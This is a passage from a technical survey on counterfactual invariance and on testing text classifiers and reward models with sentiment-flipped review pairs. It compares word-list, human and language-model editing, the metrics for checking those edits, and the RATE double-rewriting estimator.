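P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | X_Z^⊥, Z).

Someone who knows Z and the part of the text that Z doesn't affect learns nothing more about the label from the rest of the text.

Their experiment with artificial letter strings meets this condition by construction. They assigned one of two strings to each product review by coin flip, then resampled the reviews so that 30% of those with one string and 70% of those with the other had a high star rating. The string therefore predicts the rating in the resulting data. But the original review is the part of the text that the string doesn't affect, and if someone has that review and knows Z, seeing the string attached to "the" adds no information about the rating.

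The example with enthusiastic customers fails the condition. Among positive reviews alone, readers find 90% of the long ones helpful but only 30% of the short ones, so length still predicts votes when the sentiment is known. Sentiment also influences length, so length is not in the unaffected part of the text.

Full invariance greatly reduces accuracy here. If length were the only useful feature of the text, a model that labeled long reviews helpful and short ones unhelpful would be right 80% of the time. It would not be counterfactually invariant, because for 60% of customers a change of sentiment turns a long review into a short one. An invariant model must make the same prediction for both lengths, so its best option is to label every review helpful, which is right 60% of the time. Readers in this example value detail and don't care about sentiment, but the invariant model has to ignore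 detail because sentiment affects how much of it a review contains.

A real stress test might not detect these effects. Replacing "love" with "hate" doesn't change the review's length, so a model that relies on length passes the test even though it violates Definition 1.1. The edited text differs from X(negative), which would have been shorter for most customers.

Associations that fail the condition may be the more common kind in language tasks. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) contrasts the film title "Titanic" with the word "not". If a search engine tends to return positive reviews of famous films, "Titanic" will predict a positive review, but replacing the title leaves the reviewer's opinion unchanged. "Not" may also be associated with a label because of how people collected the data. In natural language inference, for instance, the workers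 who wrote the examples often created contradictions by negating the first sentence. But removing "not" also frequently changes the correct answer.

Joshi and colleagues measure how much a label depends on a feature by the probability of necessity, the probability that the label would change if the feature did. In movie reviews, it is high for "not" and near zero for "Titanic", with exceptions such as "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". They argue that negation, word overlap and other features that researchers typically study as spurious have a high probability of necessity. When those features change, the prediction often should change too, so invariance is the wrong requirement for them.

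Anthis and Veitch avoid the problem by assuming that the association is purely spurious, which removes the shared part from their analysis. That assumption is harder to justify for sentiment and helpfulness. A tester could instead redefine Z as the verdict with length held fixed. Length would then belong to the part of the text that Z does not affect, and the model would be allowed to use it. But long reviews would still be more positive on average, which conflicts with another assumption behind the graphs.

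### When the unaffected part is correlated with Z

The main limitation, according to Veitch and colleagues, is that the part of the text Z doesn't affect must also be statistically independent of Z, apart from any dependence that comes through the link between Y and Z in the graph. Text that Z doesn't affect can still be correlated with Z in other ways. Suppose Z is a film's genre, and horror fans are younger than other film-goers and use more slang. Asking one of them to review a comedy wouldn't change their slang, so slang belongs to the unaffected part, but horror reviews would still contain more of it than other reviews.

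The book buyer example has the same difficulty. A customer who mentions "the last chapter" would presumably mention it whether pleased or not. But if book buyers are more upbeat, reviews that mention chapters are more positive than average. The graph has arrows from product type to sentiment and votes, but not to the part of the text that sentiment doesn't affect. In real reviews, product type would affect that part too.

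Definition 1.1 and Lemma 3.1 hold regardless, since they concern only what changes when Z changes. But the graphs no longer imply the independence signatures, the patterns that an invariant model must show on ordinary data. A model that used the word "chapter" could be invariant to sentiment and still give higher scores to positive reviews. Kaur and colleagues studied graphs with this kind of correlation. Their example was an X-ray classifier trained on data from several hospitals, where more women visit one of the hospitals. In that case, neither of the usual independence patterns holds for the hospital, and the patterns for other nuisance variables hold only among images from the same hospital.

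Anthis and Veitch rule out such correlations by assuming that nothing else in the graph influences Z. They consider this reasonable for race or gender, which other variables in a dataset don't usually cause. Sentiment is different, because a customer's opinion of a pair of shoes depends heavily on the shoes.

A tester can classify the sentence "The sole came off in a week" in two ways, and both cause problems. If it is content that sentiment does not affect, it is still strongly correlated with sentiment, because the defect led to both the sentence and the bad opinion. If it is content that sentiment affects, it belongs to the shared part, since readers value the warning, and the association is not purely spurious. The paired test avoids the correlation problem by comparing two versions of the same review, but someone has to write the version in which this customer is happy.

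## Producing a flipped review and checking it

The tester has to write the missing half of each counterfactual pair. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) defines an ideal editor for this job. It takes a text x and a target value of Z, and returns a text that has this value and keeps all the content of x that is relevant to the label. If a model predicts how helpful a boot review is, the edit would have to reverse the reviewer's verdict without adding or removing anything a shopper could use.

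Researchers have made counterfactual pairs with planted markers, word lists, human editors and language models.

### Planted markers

In their experiment with artificial letter strings, Veitch and colleagues started from 100,000 Amazon reviews and kept the first twenty tokens of each. According to the paper's appendix, they changed "and" to "andxxxxx" and "the" to "thexxxxx" when Z was 1, and used the suffix "yyyyy" when it was 0. (The main text names "the" and "a" as the altered words.)

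Swapping the suffixes turns "thexxxxx boots leak" into "theyyyyy boots leak". The two versions differ in nothing else, so they need no checking, and any change in the prediction comes from the suffix.

A review with neither word in its first twenty tokens has no marker, so its two versions are identical and every model passes. The larger limitation is that a coin flip set the marker, making it independent of the product, the length of the review and everything else the customer wrote, whereas sentiment is tied to all of these. Planted markers can therefore show whether a training method produces invariance under ideal conditions, but not whether a helpfulness model depends on sentiment.

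### Word lists

To flip real sentiment, Veitch and colleagues used a list of positive adjectives and a list of negative ones, and replaced every listed adjective in a review with a random one from the other list. The method takes little effort, keeps the sentence structure and works well on "Great shoes!". They describe the result as only a "limited set" of pairs that differ in sentiment.

A review with no listed adjective stays unchanged. Because the replacement adjective is random, it may not suit the noun it describes. The swap also works in both directions, so a favourable review with one complaint becomes an unfavourable review with one piece of praise.

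### Human editors

Abraham et al. (2022) paid people to write the counterfactual reviews in *CEBaB*, starting from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. Each editor received a review and was asked to make the customer's opinion of one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, make it negative or hide it, while holding everything else constant. In the paper's toy example, an editor makes the food negative by changing "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter."

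Editing expanded the collection to 15,089 texts. At 25 cents an edit, the 12,790 new texts cost about $3,200, excluding checks. For the checks, five workers labeled each text for every aspect, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, at least three of the five workers agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

Many of the edits were large. Abraham and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn each original into its edit and divided by the length of the longer text. The results cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, and at 0.77 little of the original wording remains.

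The 99% figure shows that the chosen aspect changed, but not that everything else stayed the same. A random sample of pairs in the paper includes several off-target changes:

- To make the noise negative, an editor changed "this is a HOTEL restaurant" to "this is an extremely loud restaurant". The new version no longer mentions the hotel, and its star rating fell from 3 to 1.
- One edited review reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Another edit of the same original, meant to hide the customer's opinion of the ambiance, reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The dataset treats them as differing only in ambiance, but workers gave one of them 1 star and the other 5.
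- Two versions of a review of a jazz brunch differ in their opinion of the service. One also calls the ambiance "quiet" and the other calls it "quite", so at least one edit changed the spelling.
- An editor turned a complaint about pasta into praise but left "Very poor" near the end. The review now contradicts itself, unless those words refer to the 45-minute wait.

Different edits can also meet the same goal. The dataset contains 176 pairs of edits made to the same review with the same goal. Workers agreed on a star rating for each text in 132 of these pairs, and in most of those the two ratings differed by at most one star. A tester with only one edit per review cannot see this variation.

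The effect of an edit also depends on which aspect it changes. Changing the sentiment about food from negative to positive raised the workers' star ratings by an average of 1.84, while the same change for noise raised them by 0.72. An instruction to "flip the sentiment" that doesn't name an aspect could therefore produce a strong or a weak change.

Editors might also leave traces of their own style. To test for this, Abraham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to identify which of the ten most prolific workers had written a text. It was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, so the editors were hard to tell apart. The experiment didn't test whether a model could distinguish edited reviews from originals, which matters more for a stress test.

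Another option is to find a suitable real review instead of editing one. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paired each CEBaB review with another that had the desired value for one aspect and the same values for the other three. This gave them 74,574 pairs, compared with 19,684 from human edits. Real customers wrote both texts in a matched pair, but usually about different restaurants and dishes.

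Abraham and colleagues used the change in a model's output between a review and its match to predict the change between that review and its human edit. For BERT, the predicted size of the change was off by 0.44 on average, compared with 0.67 for a random guess. Matching therefore captures some of the effect of an edit, but is a rough substitute for one.

### Rewriting with a language model

A language model rewrites the whole review according to a written instruction, which usually names the change to make and forbids all others. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026), a model rewrites each news article in a positive, a negative and a neutral tone, under instructions to keep all the facts. This suits news, since a journalist can report the same event in several tones, but it is harder to do with product reviews, where the facts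 are often the complaint.

*Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026) applies the method to political posts, with instructions to reverse the sentiment but keep the topic, informal style and political context. The study leaves out neutral posts, which have no clear opposite. Each language model rewrites the posts it will later classify, so the models being compared classify different texts. A model that misses irony when classifying posts may also miss it when rewriting them.

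Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus to change the gender of the people described in short biographies, telling it to change only the parts that express gender, mostly names and pronouns. Even for this easier task, they had to restrict their test set. For paralegals, they included only biographies that Opus could turn into male, female and neutral versions. They also warn that an edit in one direction may need only a small substitution, while the reverse needs a longer or less fluent rewrite. This is likely with sentiment. Turning "I like these boots" into a complaint takes a one-word change, but turning "The sole came off in a week" into praise requires inventing a new detail.

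Language models can also change the meaning of a text when told to edit it lightly. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave 86 student essays about self-driving cars to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku. The instructions included making "minimal edits" and correcting only grammar. They compared the results with the students' own revisions using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The models' revisions moved further from the originals than the students' did, and mostly in the same direction.

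One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, claude-haiku reversed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the second, so the passage contradicted itself.

However, the models had received an expert's written feedback on each essay. Some of the new content may have come from that feedback, so the study probably overstates how far a model would stray if given only a short instruction. Also, none of the three models was its developer's strongest.

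### One boot review, edited two ways

An invented review shows how these faults look in practice:

> Great boots. The leather is soft and my feet stayed dry through a wet week in Wales. Delivery was slow but I'd definately buy them again.

Suppose the word lists include "great", "soft" and "slow", but not "dry" or "wet". A random swap could produce this version:

> Awful boots. The leather is rude and my feet stayed dry through a wet week in Wales. Delivery was superb but I'd definately buy them again.

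A language model told to make the review negative and change nothing else might write:

> Awful boots. The leather is stiff and my feet were soaked within an hour. Delivery was slow and I definitely wouldn't buy them again. Save your money.

| Original | Word-list swap | Language-model rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Great boots | "Awful": intended | "Awful": intended |
| Soft leather | "Rude": off-target, since it no longer describes leather | "Stiff": a changed fact, which some definitions of sentiment allow |
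| Feet stayed dry through a wet week | Unchanged: contradicts "awful" | "Soaked within an hour": off-target, since it invents a defect and drops the week of use |
| Slow delivery | "Superb": off-target, since a complaint became praise | Unchanged |
| Would "definately" buy again | Unchanged: contradicts "awful" | Wouldn't buy again: intended. Corrected spelling: off-target |
| No advice to shoppers | Unchanged | "Save your money": off-target |

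The swapped version is barely negative, so an unchanged prediction from a helpfulness model doesn't show that the model ignores sentiment. The rewrite is clearly negative, but a changed prediction could be due to the leak, the corrected spelling or the advice.

### Checking the pair

A good flip changes the sentiment, keeps the other content, makes a small edit, reads fluently and doesn't contradict itself. Researchers have automatic scores for all five properties, but a bad pair can score well on any one of them.

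To check that the sentiment changed, they usually run a sentiment classifier M on both versions. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, compute its prediction change rate over N pairs:

(1/N) Σ 1[M(xᵢ) ≠ M(x′ᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is an original text, x′ᵢ is its rewrite, and 1[...] equals 1 if the predicted sentiment differs between them and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier may be wrong, for example by calling the swapped boot review negative because of the word "awful". M should not be the model under test, because a tester who kept rewriting a review until the helpfulness model changed its prediction would find failures in almost any model.

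For the other content, a common score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings e(x) and e(x′):

e(x) · e(x′) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x′)‖)

The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, so a rewriter that changes nothing gets a perfect score. The score can't be used to separate intended changes from unintended ones, because reversing the verdict and inventing a leak can both lower it.

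Some scores account for where the change occurred. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, convert the original sentence and its rewrite into graphs that record relations such as who did what to whom. They exclude the opinion that is supposed to change, then divide the number of links the two graphs share by the number that appear in either. If the original has ten such links and the rewrite keeps nine and adds one, the score is 9/11, or 0.82. This can catch a changed comparison or a missing cause if the software parses both sentences correctly.

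Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, use film reviews in which people have marked the passages that support the verdict. They calculate the share of edits that fall inside those passages. Edits elsewhere may be off-target, but an edit inside a marked passage can still change a fact. In a shoe review, readers would mark "The sole came off in a week" as evidence for a bad verdict, so replacing it with a sole that lasted a year would count as on target.

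For the size of the edit, Rafiuddin and colleagues use

1 − d(x, x′) / |x|

where d is the number of words to insert, delete or replace, and |x| is the length of the original in words. The boot review has 26 words. The word-list swap replaces three of them and scores 0.88, while the language-model rewrite needs 17 changes and scores 0.35. The version with rude leather and superb delivery therefore comes out far ahead. Kalyvas and colleagues divide by the length of the longer text instead, so that a much longer rewrite cannot score below zero.

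The usual measure of fluency is perplexity. For a text of n tokens, it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. The measure should catch "The leather is rude", but it can also reward a rewriter for correcting "definately". In a stress test, a rewrite should be about as fluent as the original, even if the original is badly written.

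Matton and colleagues use similar probabilities to check whether editing is worse in one direction. For each example, they compare the probabilities a language model gives to the different versions. If one value of Z typically receives more than 80% of the total, they stop relying on those probabilities. The imbalance may come from poor editing in one direction or from a real pattern in the data. If most customers write positive reviews, the positive version may be more probable even if both edits are good.

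Contradiction checks look for positive and negative words about the same thing. Rafiuddin and colleagues give the example "The trackpad is poor and smooth", which came from changing "nice" to "poor" and leaving "smooth" alone. These checks could miss the contradiction between "awful boots" and feet that stayed dry for a week, because spotting it requires knowing what boots are for. They could also reject honest mixed opinions, such as "ugly but comfortable".

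People who read both versions side by side can catch many of these faults if asked to look for them. CEBaB's workers judged the sentiment of four aspects and the overall rating, so their check did not catch the missing hotel. The audit of UNMASK's edits likewise covered only the label.

### How well recent language models do

Wang and colleagues had three open models rewrite IMDB film reviews so that BERT would predict the opposite sentiment. They compared a single prompt for a minimal edit with a method that allows several attempts. After each failure, the rewriting model comments on its own text and tries again, stopping once BERT's prediction changes.

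| Rewriter | One prompt: BERT's prediction changed | One prompt: similarity | Repeated attempts: BERT's prediction changed | Repeated attempts: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 58.5% | 0.584 | 98.4% | 0.822 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.4% | 0.900 | 98.0% | 0.878 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 92.4% | 0.868 | 99.6% | 0.895 |

With a single prompt, Qwen's rewrites were the most similar to the originals, but almost a third of them didn't change BERT's prediction. Some of that similarity may come from edits that were too small to change the prediction.

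Repeated attempts nearly always changed BERT's prediction. But stopping at the first success selects texts that change the prediction, including any that BERT misclassifies. This suits Wang and colleagues, who want to explain BERT's behaviour. A tester who needs reviews whose sentiment has actually changed would have to check them with people or another classifier.

Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the largest with more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, rewrote it to get the opposite label and then classified the rewrite. Each doubling of model size raised the share of successful rewrites by about 12 percentage points. Larger models also placed more of their edits in the passages people had marked as evidence. Size had little relation to how similar the rewrite was to the original, so the larger models were better mainly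 at finding the right words to change.

The researchers also asked the models to identify the important words before editing them. The edits became smaller and matched the marked passages better, but they changed the predicted label less often. A prompt that keeps a rewriter close to the original can therefore leave the sentiment only partly reversed. Both model families date from 2024, so newer rewriters may do better.

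*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) reports human judgements of small edits for a different task, in which a language model altered research papers to make their reasoning unsound. Annotators found 91.3% of the edits plausible but only 79.4% minimal, so about one in five changed more than necessary. Splitting the work into several steps, each with an explanation, substantially improved the results.

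### Flipping the opinion of one aspect

Rafiuddin and colleagues make the task more precise by changing the customer's opinion of a single aspect of a product. In "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull", the edit should reverse the opinion of the battery and leave the opinion of the screen alone. The screen then provides a test for off-target changes. Their system, CAVE-ABSA, works in five steps:

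1. It finds the words that express the opinion, using their distance from the name of the aspect and their grammatical links to it.
2. It rewrites only those words or the clause that contains them.
3. It repairs the grammar, with instructions to preserve names, numbers and facts about the product.
4. It compares the meaning graphs of the two sentences.
5. It rejects candidates that fail the checks and ranks the rest by a weighted score.

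In step 5, a classifier must confirm that the target opinion changed and that the opinions on all other aspects stayed the same. The system leaves out neutral opinions, as the study of Spanish posts does.

The researchers compared CAVE-ABSA with five simpler methods, mainly on laptop reviews. Masked-word replacement hides the opinion words and has a language model fill the gaps. Graph editing changes the sentence's meaning graph and generates new text from it. Attribution-guided rewriting replaces the words that most affect a sentiment classifier with an opposite expression.

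| Method | Target opinion changed | Other opinions kept | Contradictions left | Fluency (0–100) | Candidates retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-list replacement | 76.4% | 61.8% | 46.7% | 51.2 | 41.8% |
| Masked-word replacement | 57.9% | 73.6% | 18.9% | 84.7 | 46.2% |
| Graph editing | 66.5% | 67.4% | 32.8% | 47.9 | 38.5% |
| Prompt-only rewriting | 84.8% | 64.2% | 14.6% | 91.3 | 52.7% |
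| Attribution-guided rewriting | 85.7% | 81.3% | 10.9% | 87.5 | 63.4% |
| CAVE-ABSA | 92.4% | 91.1% | 4.6% | 91.8 | 68.9% |

Prompt-only rewriting produced fluent text with far fewer contradictions than word lists, but it was hardly better at preserving the other opinions (64.2% against 61.8%). A tester who checked only the target and fluency would miss this weakness.

The paper doesn't report what share of candidates passed all three tests (target, other opinions and contradictions), but the table sets limits. For word lists, the share is at most 53.3%, because 46.7% of candidates contain contradictions. For CAVE-ABSA, it is at least 78.9%, even if no candidate failed more than one test.

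Automatic judges produced all these figures, and the paper doesn't identify the "external evaluator" that looked for contradictions. The quality scores also cover only the retained candidates. CAVE-ABSA discarded 31.1% of the sentences it generated, probably not at random. If the hardest reviews to flip drop out, a model can pass the stress test without being tested on them.

Removing parts of the system shows what each contributes. Without the check on other aspects, the system changed the target opinion slightly more often, in 94.1% of cases, but kept the other opinions in only 69.6%. When it could rewrite the whole sentence instead of only the opinion words, it kept the other opinions in 77.9% of cases. Without the contradiction filter, it retained more candidates, but the share with contradictions rose from 4.6% to 13.8%.

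The researchers also replaced the aspect-level classifier with an ordinary sentiment classifier that judges the whole sentence. The share of candidates that kept the other opinions fell from 91.1% to 74.8%. Most sentiment flips for stress tests rely on an ordinary classifier, which does little to detect edits that change more than they should.

Even edits that CAVE-ABSA presents as good examples can change facts about the product. The paper counts changing "lasts all day" to "drains quickly" as valid because it changes the opinion of the battery but not of the screen. But the edit also replaces a good battery with a bad one, so a change in a helpfulness model's prediction might be justified.

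Rafiuddin and colleagues then used the pairs to test four models that predict the opinion a review expresses about each aspect. The best, based on DeBERTa, was 87.2% accurate on the original reviews. When an edit reversed the opinion about the target aspect, the model changed its prediction in only 72.1% of cases. It kept its predictions for the other aspects in 83.5% of cases.

Faulty edits could explain some of these failures. The DeBERTa model changed its predictions for other aspects in 16.5% of cases, but the automatic judges flagged 8.9% of the retained edits for altering another opinion. If the judges are right, up to about half of the model's apparent mistakes could be correct responses to faulty edits.

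The researchers also added edited reviews to a model's training data, with these results:

| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Score on counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 87.2% | 62.8% |
| With word-list edits | 86.8% | 64.1% |
| With graph edits | 86.9% | 65.3% |
| With prompt-only edits | 87.6% | 68.7% |
| With CAVE-ABSA edits | 88.4% | 74.6% |

CAVE-ABSA's edits improved the score on counterfactual pairs by 11.8 points but accuracy on original reviews by only 1.2 points, and the paper gives no error margins. If the same system also produced the test pairs, part of the larger gain may come from the model learning that system's phrasing.

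These edits teach a model to change its answer when an opinion changes. To train a helpfulness model to ignore sentiment, a developer would give both versions the same label. That label would be wrong whenever the edit added or removed a useful warning, so the model would learn to ignore information that readers value.

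## Measuring the response when rewrites are imperfect

The tester runs the model on both versions of every review, then has to summarize thousands of paired outputs in a few numbers. Some summaries are zero even when the model reacts strongly to sentiment. Others are above zero for a model that ignores sentiment, because the rewriter also changed something else.

### Three measures that can disagree

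Suppose the helpfulness model gives each review x a probability p(x) of being helpful, and labels it helpful if p(x) is at least 0.5. For pair i, let Δᵢ be the probability for the positive version minus the probability for the negative one. Over N pairs, a tester can report:

- the prediction change rate, which is the share of pairs on which the predicted label changes
- the mean absolute change, (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|
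- the mean signed change, (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

Suppose the model treats complaints about hiking boots as useful and complaints about sandals as noise. Positive sentiment lowers the predicted probability that a review is useful by 0.2 for boots and raises it by 0.2 for sandals, and the test set contains equal numbers of each. The mean signed change is 0, but the mean absolute change is 0.2. The prediction change rate depends on where the probabilities lie. If the two versions of each review score 0.6 and 0.8, no label changes, but if they score 0.4 and 0.6, every label does.

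Counterfactual invariance requires Δᵢ = 0 for every pair. A mean absolute change of zero establishes this for the pairs tested, but a signed mean of zero does not. The signed mean estimates the average treatment effect, which a site can use to check whether the model would push negative reviews down the page overall.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, measured both the average effect of each name and the spread of scores within each comment. They took 1,000 Reddit comments, replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures, and scored the results with a toxicity model on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over comments, some names raised the score by just over 0.03 and others lowered it by almost 0.02. If each name had shifted every comment by the same amount, the scores for any one comment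 would have spanned about 0.05. They spanned 0.107 on average, so much of the effect of a name depended on the comment and was hidden by averaging over comments.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also varied the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. Depending on the threshold, 10% to 40% of the comments that the model labeled toxic in at least one version were labeled toxic in only one. A prediction change rate therefore depends on the threshold as well as the model.

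The prediction change rate misses any change in a model's score that doesn't cross the threshold, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues found a clear case in short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.5 in the language model Qwen3-32B. But the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. The prediction change rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for the gender change than for a paraphrase.

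### How a corrected typo passes for an effect of sentiment

All three measures assume that the two texts differ only in sentiment. Suppose a model ignores sentiment but scores well-spelled reviews 0.1 higher than badly spelled ones, and a rewriter corrects spelling whenever it flips a review.

If the customer was happy, the positive version is the misspelled original and the negative version is the corrected rewrite, so Δ is −0.1. If the customer was unhappy, the positive version is the corrected rewrite and Δ is +0.1. A tester who starts only from positive reviews would conclude that the model favours complaints, and one who starts only from negative reviews would conclude the opposite.

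More generally, let τ be the true effect of positive sentiment and g the gain from the correction. Happy customers' reviews give τ − g and unhappy customers' reviews give τ + g. If a share q of the reviews is positive, the signed mean is

τ + (1 − 2q)g

The error is zero when q is one half. In this example, it is −0.06 for a test set with 80% positive reviews. The mean absolute change is 0.1 for any mix of positive and negative reviews, because taking absolute values prevents the errors from cancelling.

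### Rewriting twice

RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, removes this error by comparing two texts that have both been through the rewriter:

1. Take a review and record its sentiment, with Z = 1 for positive and Z = 0 for negative.
2. Have a language model rewrite the review with the opposite sentiment, telling it to change nothing else.
3. Have the same language model rewrite the result back to the original sentiment.
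4. Score the two rewritten texts, and subtract the negative one's score from the positive one's.

The original review supplies the content, but its score plays no part in the estimate.

The paper writes W for the tested attribute and uses Z for features that survive rewriting. Here Z remains the tested attribute. Let R(x) be the score that a reward model gives to text x, and let Re(x, z) be the rewrite of x with sentiment z. (A reward model also reads the prompt that a text answers, but the prompt stays the same throughout.) For a positive original, the estimated effect is

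R(Re(Re(x, 0), 1)) − R(Re(x, 0))

and for a negative original it is

R(Re(x, 1)) − R(Re(Re(x, 1), 0))

The mean of the first expression over the n₁ positive originals estimates the average effect on texts that have the attribute, which statisticians call the effect on the treated, or ATT. The mean of the second over the n₀ negative originals estimates the effect on texts without it, the ATU. The overall average treatment effect combines them in proportion:

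ATE = (n₁ · ATT + n₀ · ATU) / (n₁ + n₀)

The two parts can differ. Turning praise into a complaint might cost a review more points than turning a complaint into praise would gain.

In the paper's typo example, the original has the tested attribute and scores −7.6, while both rewrites score −5.6. Single rewriting compares the original with the first rewrite and gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which looks like a penalty for the attribute. Double rewriting compares the two rewrites and gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Both rewrites have corrected text, so the two-point effect of the correction cancels out.

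The extra step is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

### When the errors cancel

The proof that RATE works divides the score into two parts, A(Z, U) and B(V). A(Z, U) depends on the sentiment Z and on features U that survive rewriting, such as the topic. B(V) depends on features V that the rewriter may alter, such as spelling, formatting and word choice.

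Reber and colleagues make two assumptions. First, the rewriter's errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so V follows the same distribution whether the rewriter makes a text positive or negative. Second, those errors add to the score without interacting with anything else, so R = A(Z, U) + B(V). The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

A(1, U) − A(0, U) + E[B(V)] − E[B(V)]

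The last two terms cancel, leaving the effect of sentiment. If scores are bounded, the estimate is right on average, and its random error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of texts. Sentiment may still interact with the topic, since both belong to A.

Sentiment flips can easily break the first assumption. Suppose a rewriter invents a specific defect whenever it makes a boot review negative, but adds only vague praise when it makes one positive. A model that ignores sentiment and gives one extra point for a specific fact would score every negative rewrite 3 and every positive rewrite 2. RATE would estimate an effect of −1 when the true effect is 0, and testing more reviews would make the tester more confident in the wrong estimate.

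One of the paper's samples has a similar fault. GPT-4o made an answer about a criminal justice degree negative by changing "able to" to "unable to" in a statement about what the degree can do, and the second rewrite changed it back. ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored the three texts 0.107, 0.039 and 0.109, so single rewriting gives an effect of 0.068 and double rewriting gives 0.070. The first rewrite changed a factual claim along with the sentiment, and the second changed both back, so double rewriting did not separate the effect of the sentiment from that of the claim.

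The second assumption would fail for a model that penalises spelling mistakes only in complaints. Suppose it gives 5 points to a misspelled positive review, 3 to a misspelled complaint, and 5 to either one with the spelling corrected. Sentiment then changes the score by two points on the misspelled reviews that customers send in, but RATE estimates an effect of zero because it compares two corrected texts.

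Single and double rewriting can also give different effects because the original text was mislabeled. One dataset labeled an answer negative although it called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. GPT-4o's positive rewrite called the soup "wonderful", and its second rewrite called it "disappointing". The original scored 0.100, the first rewrite 0.102 and the second 0.051, so single rewriting gives an effect of 0.002 and double rewriting gives 0.052. Only the second rewrite contained a real complaint. Reber and colleagues advise using only datasets where the attribute is clearly defined for nearly every text. In another of their examples, a neutral question asked how to fold clothes so that they are "always the same size", and GPT-4o's second rewrite asked about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size".

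### Testing the method

Nobody knows the true effect of length or sentiment on a typical reward model, so Reber and colleagues built cases in which they could predict how a good estimate should behave. In one, they added typos, which the rewriter can correct but which have nothing to do with the tested attribute. The typos should therefore distort the single-rewrite estimate but not the double-rewrite estimate.

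Another test treated a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, as a reward model. Because the classifier is accurate, lengthening a film review should barely change its positive-sentiment score. The researchers drew samples of 9,148 IMDB reviews in which length and sentiment were correlated to different degrees. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short.

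A naive estimate of the effect of length is the average score of long reviews minus that of short ones. This estimate grew large as the link between length and sentiment strengthened, because in the last sample it compared positive reviews with negative ones. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. We don't know that the true effect is zero, but that is a reasonable assumption for this classifier.

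A further test measured how helpfulness affects ArmoRM's scores on 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, complexity and other qualities. As the researchers made helpful answers more likely to be complex, the naive estimate rose. Both rewriting estimates stayed almost constant, double rewriting more so. This shows that RATE's estimate depends little on how often helpful answers are also complex. It doesn't show that the estimate is correct, because a rewriter that consistently made one error when adding helpfulness and another when removing it would also give a constant estimate.

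### Length bias in real reward models

Reber and colleagues measured the preference for long answers in FsfairX, an open reward model, and in a model that the company NCSOFT built to remove several of FsfairX's suspected biases, including length bias. The naive estimate of FsfairX's length bias was larger than RATE's, so earlier evaluations may have exaggerated the bias. By RATE's estimate, NCSOFT's model removed the remaining length bias but began to penalise complex answers. ArmoRM limited the length bias without penalising complexity.

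Single and double rewriting gave very different estimates of the length effect on ELI5, a collection of answers to questions on Reddit. Eight randomly sampled answers printed in the paper, with ArmoRM's scores, suggest why. One begins "Pros for ssd's" and scores 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version, which corrects this to "Pros for SSDs", scores 0.174, and shortening that version gives 0.163. The estimated length effect for this answer is 0.040 with single rewriting and 0.010 with double. Across all eight answers, the average is 0.019 with single rewriting and 0.002 with double. Eight texts are far too few to estimate the effect, but they show how much of an apparent preference for length can be a preference for tidier writing.

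Length bias still appears under double rewriting. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to four reward models and three language models acting as judges. For the length test, GPT-4o padded answers to 100 questions, then rewrote the padded versions to be concise again. On average, the models preferred the padded version in 60.1% of pairs.

This figure counts wins, while RATE's estimate averages the size of the score differences, so a model can prefer the longer text in most pairs and still have an average effect near zero. The two groups also tested different models and different kinds of lengthening. Bharadwaj and colleagues had people judge the same rewritten pairs, which helps because the people also saw any off-target changes. The language-model judges disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. The reward models very often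 preferred text with lists and other visible structure, but so did people.

### Why an average cannot certify a pair

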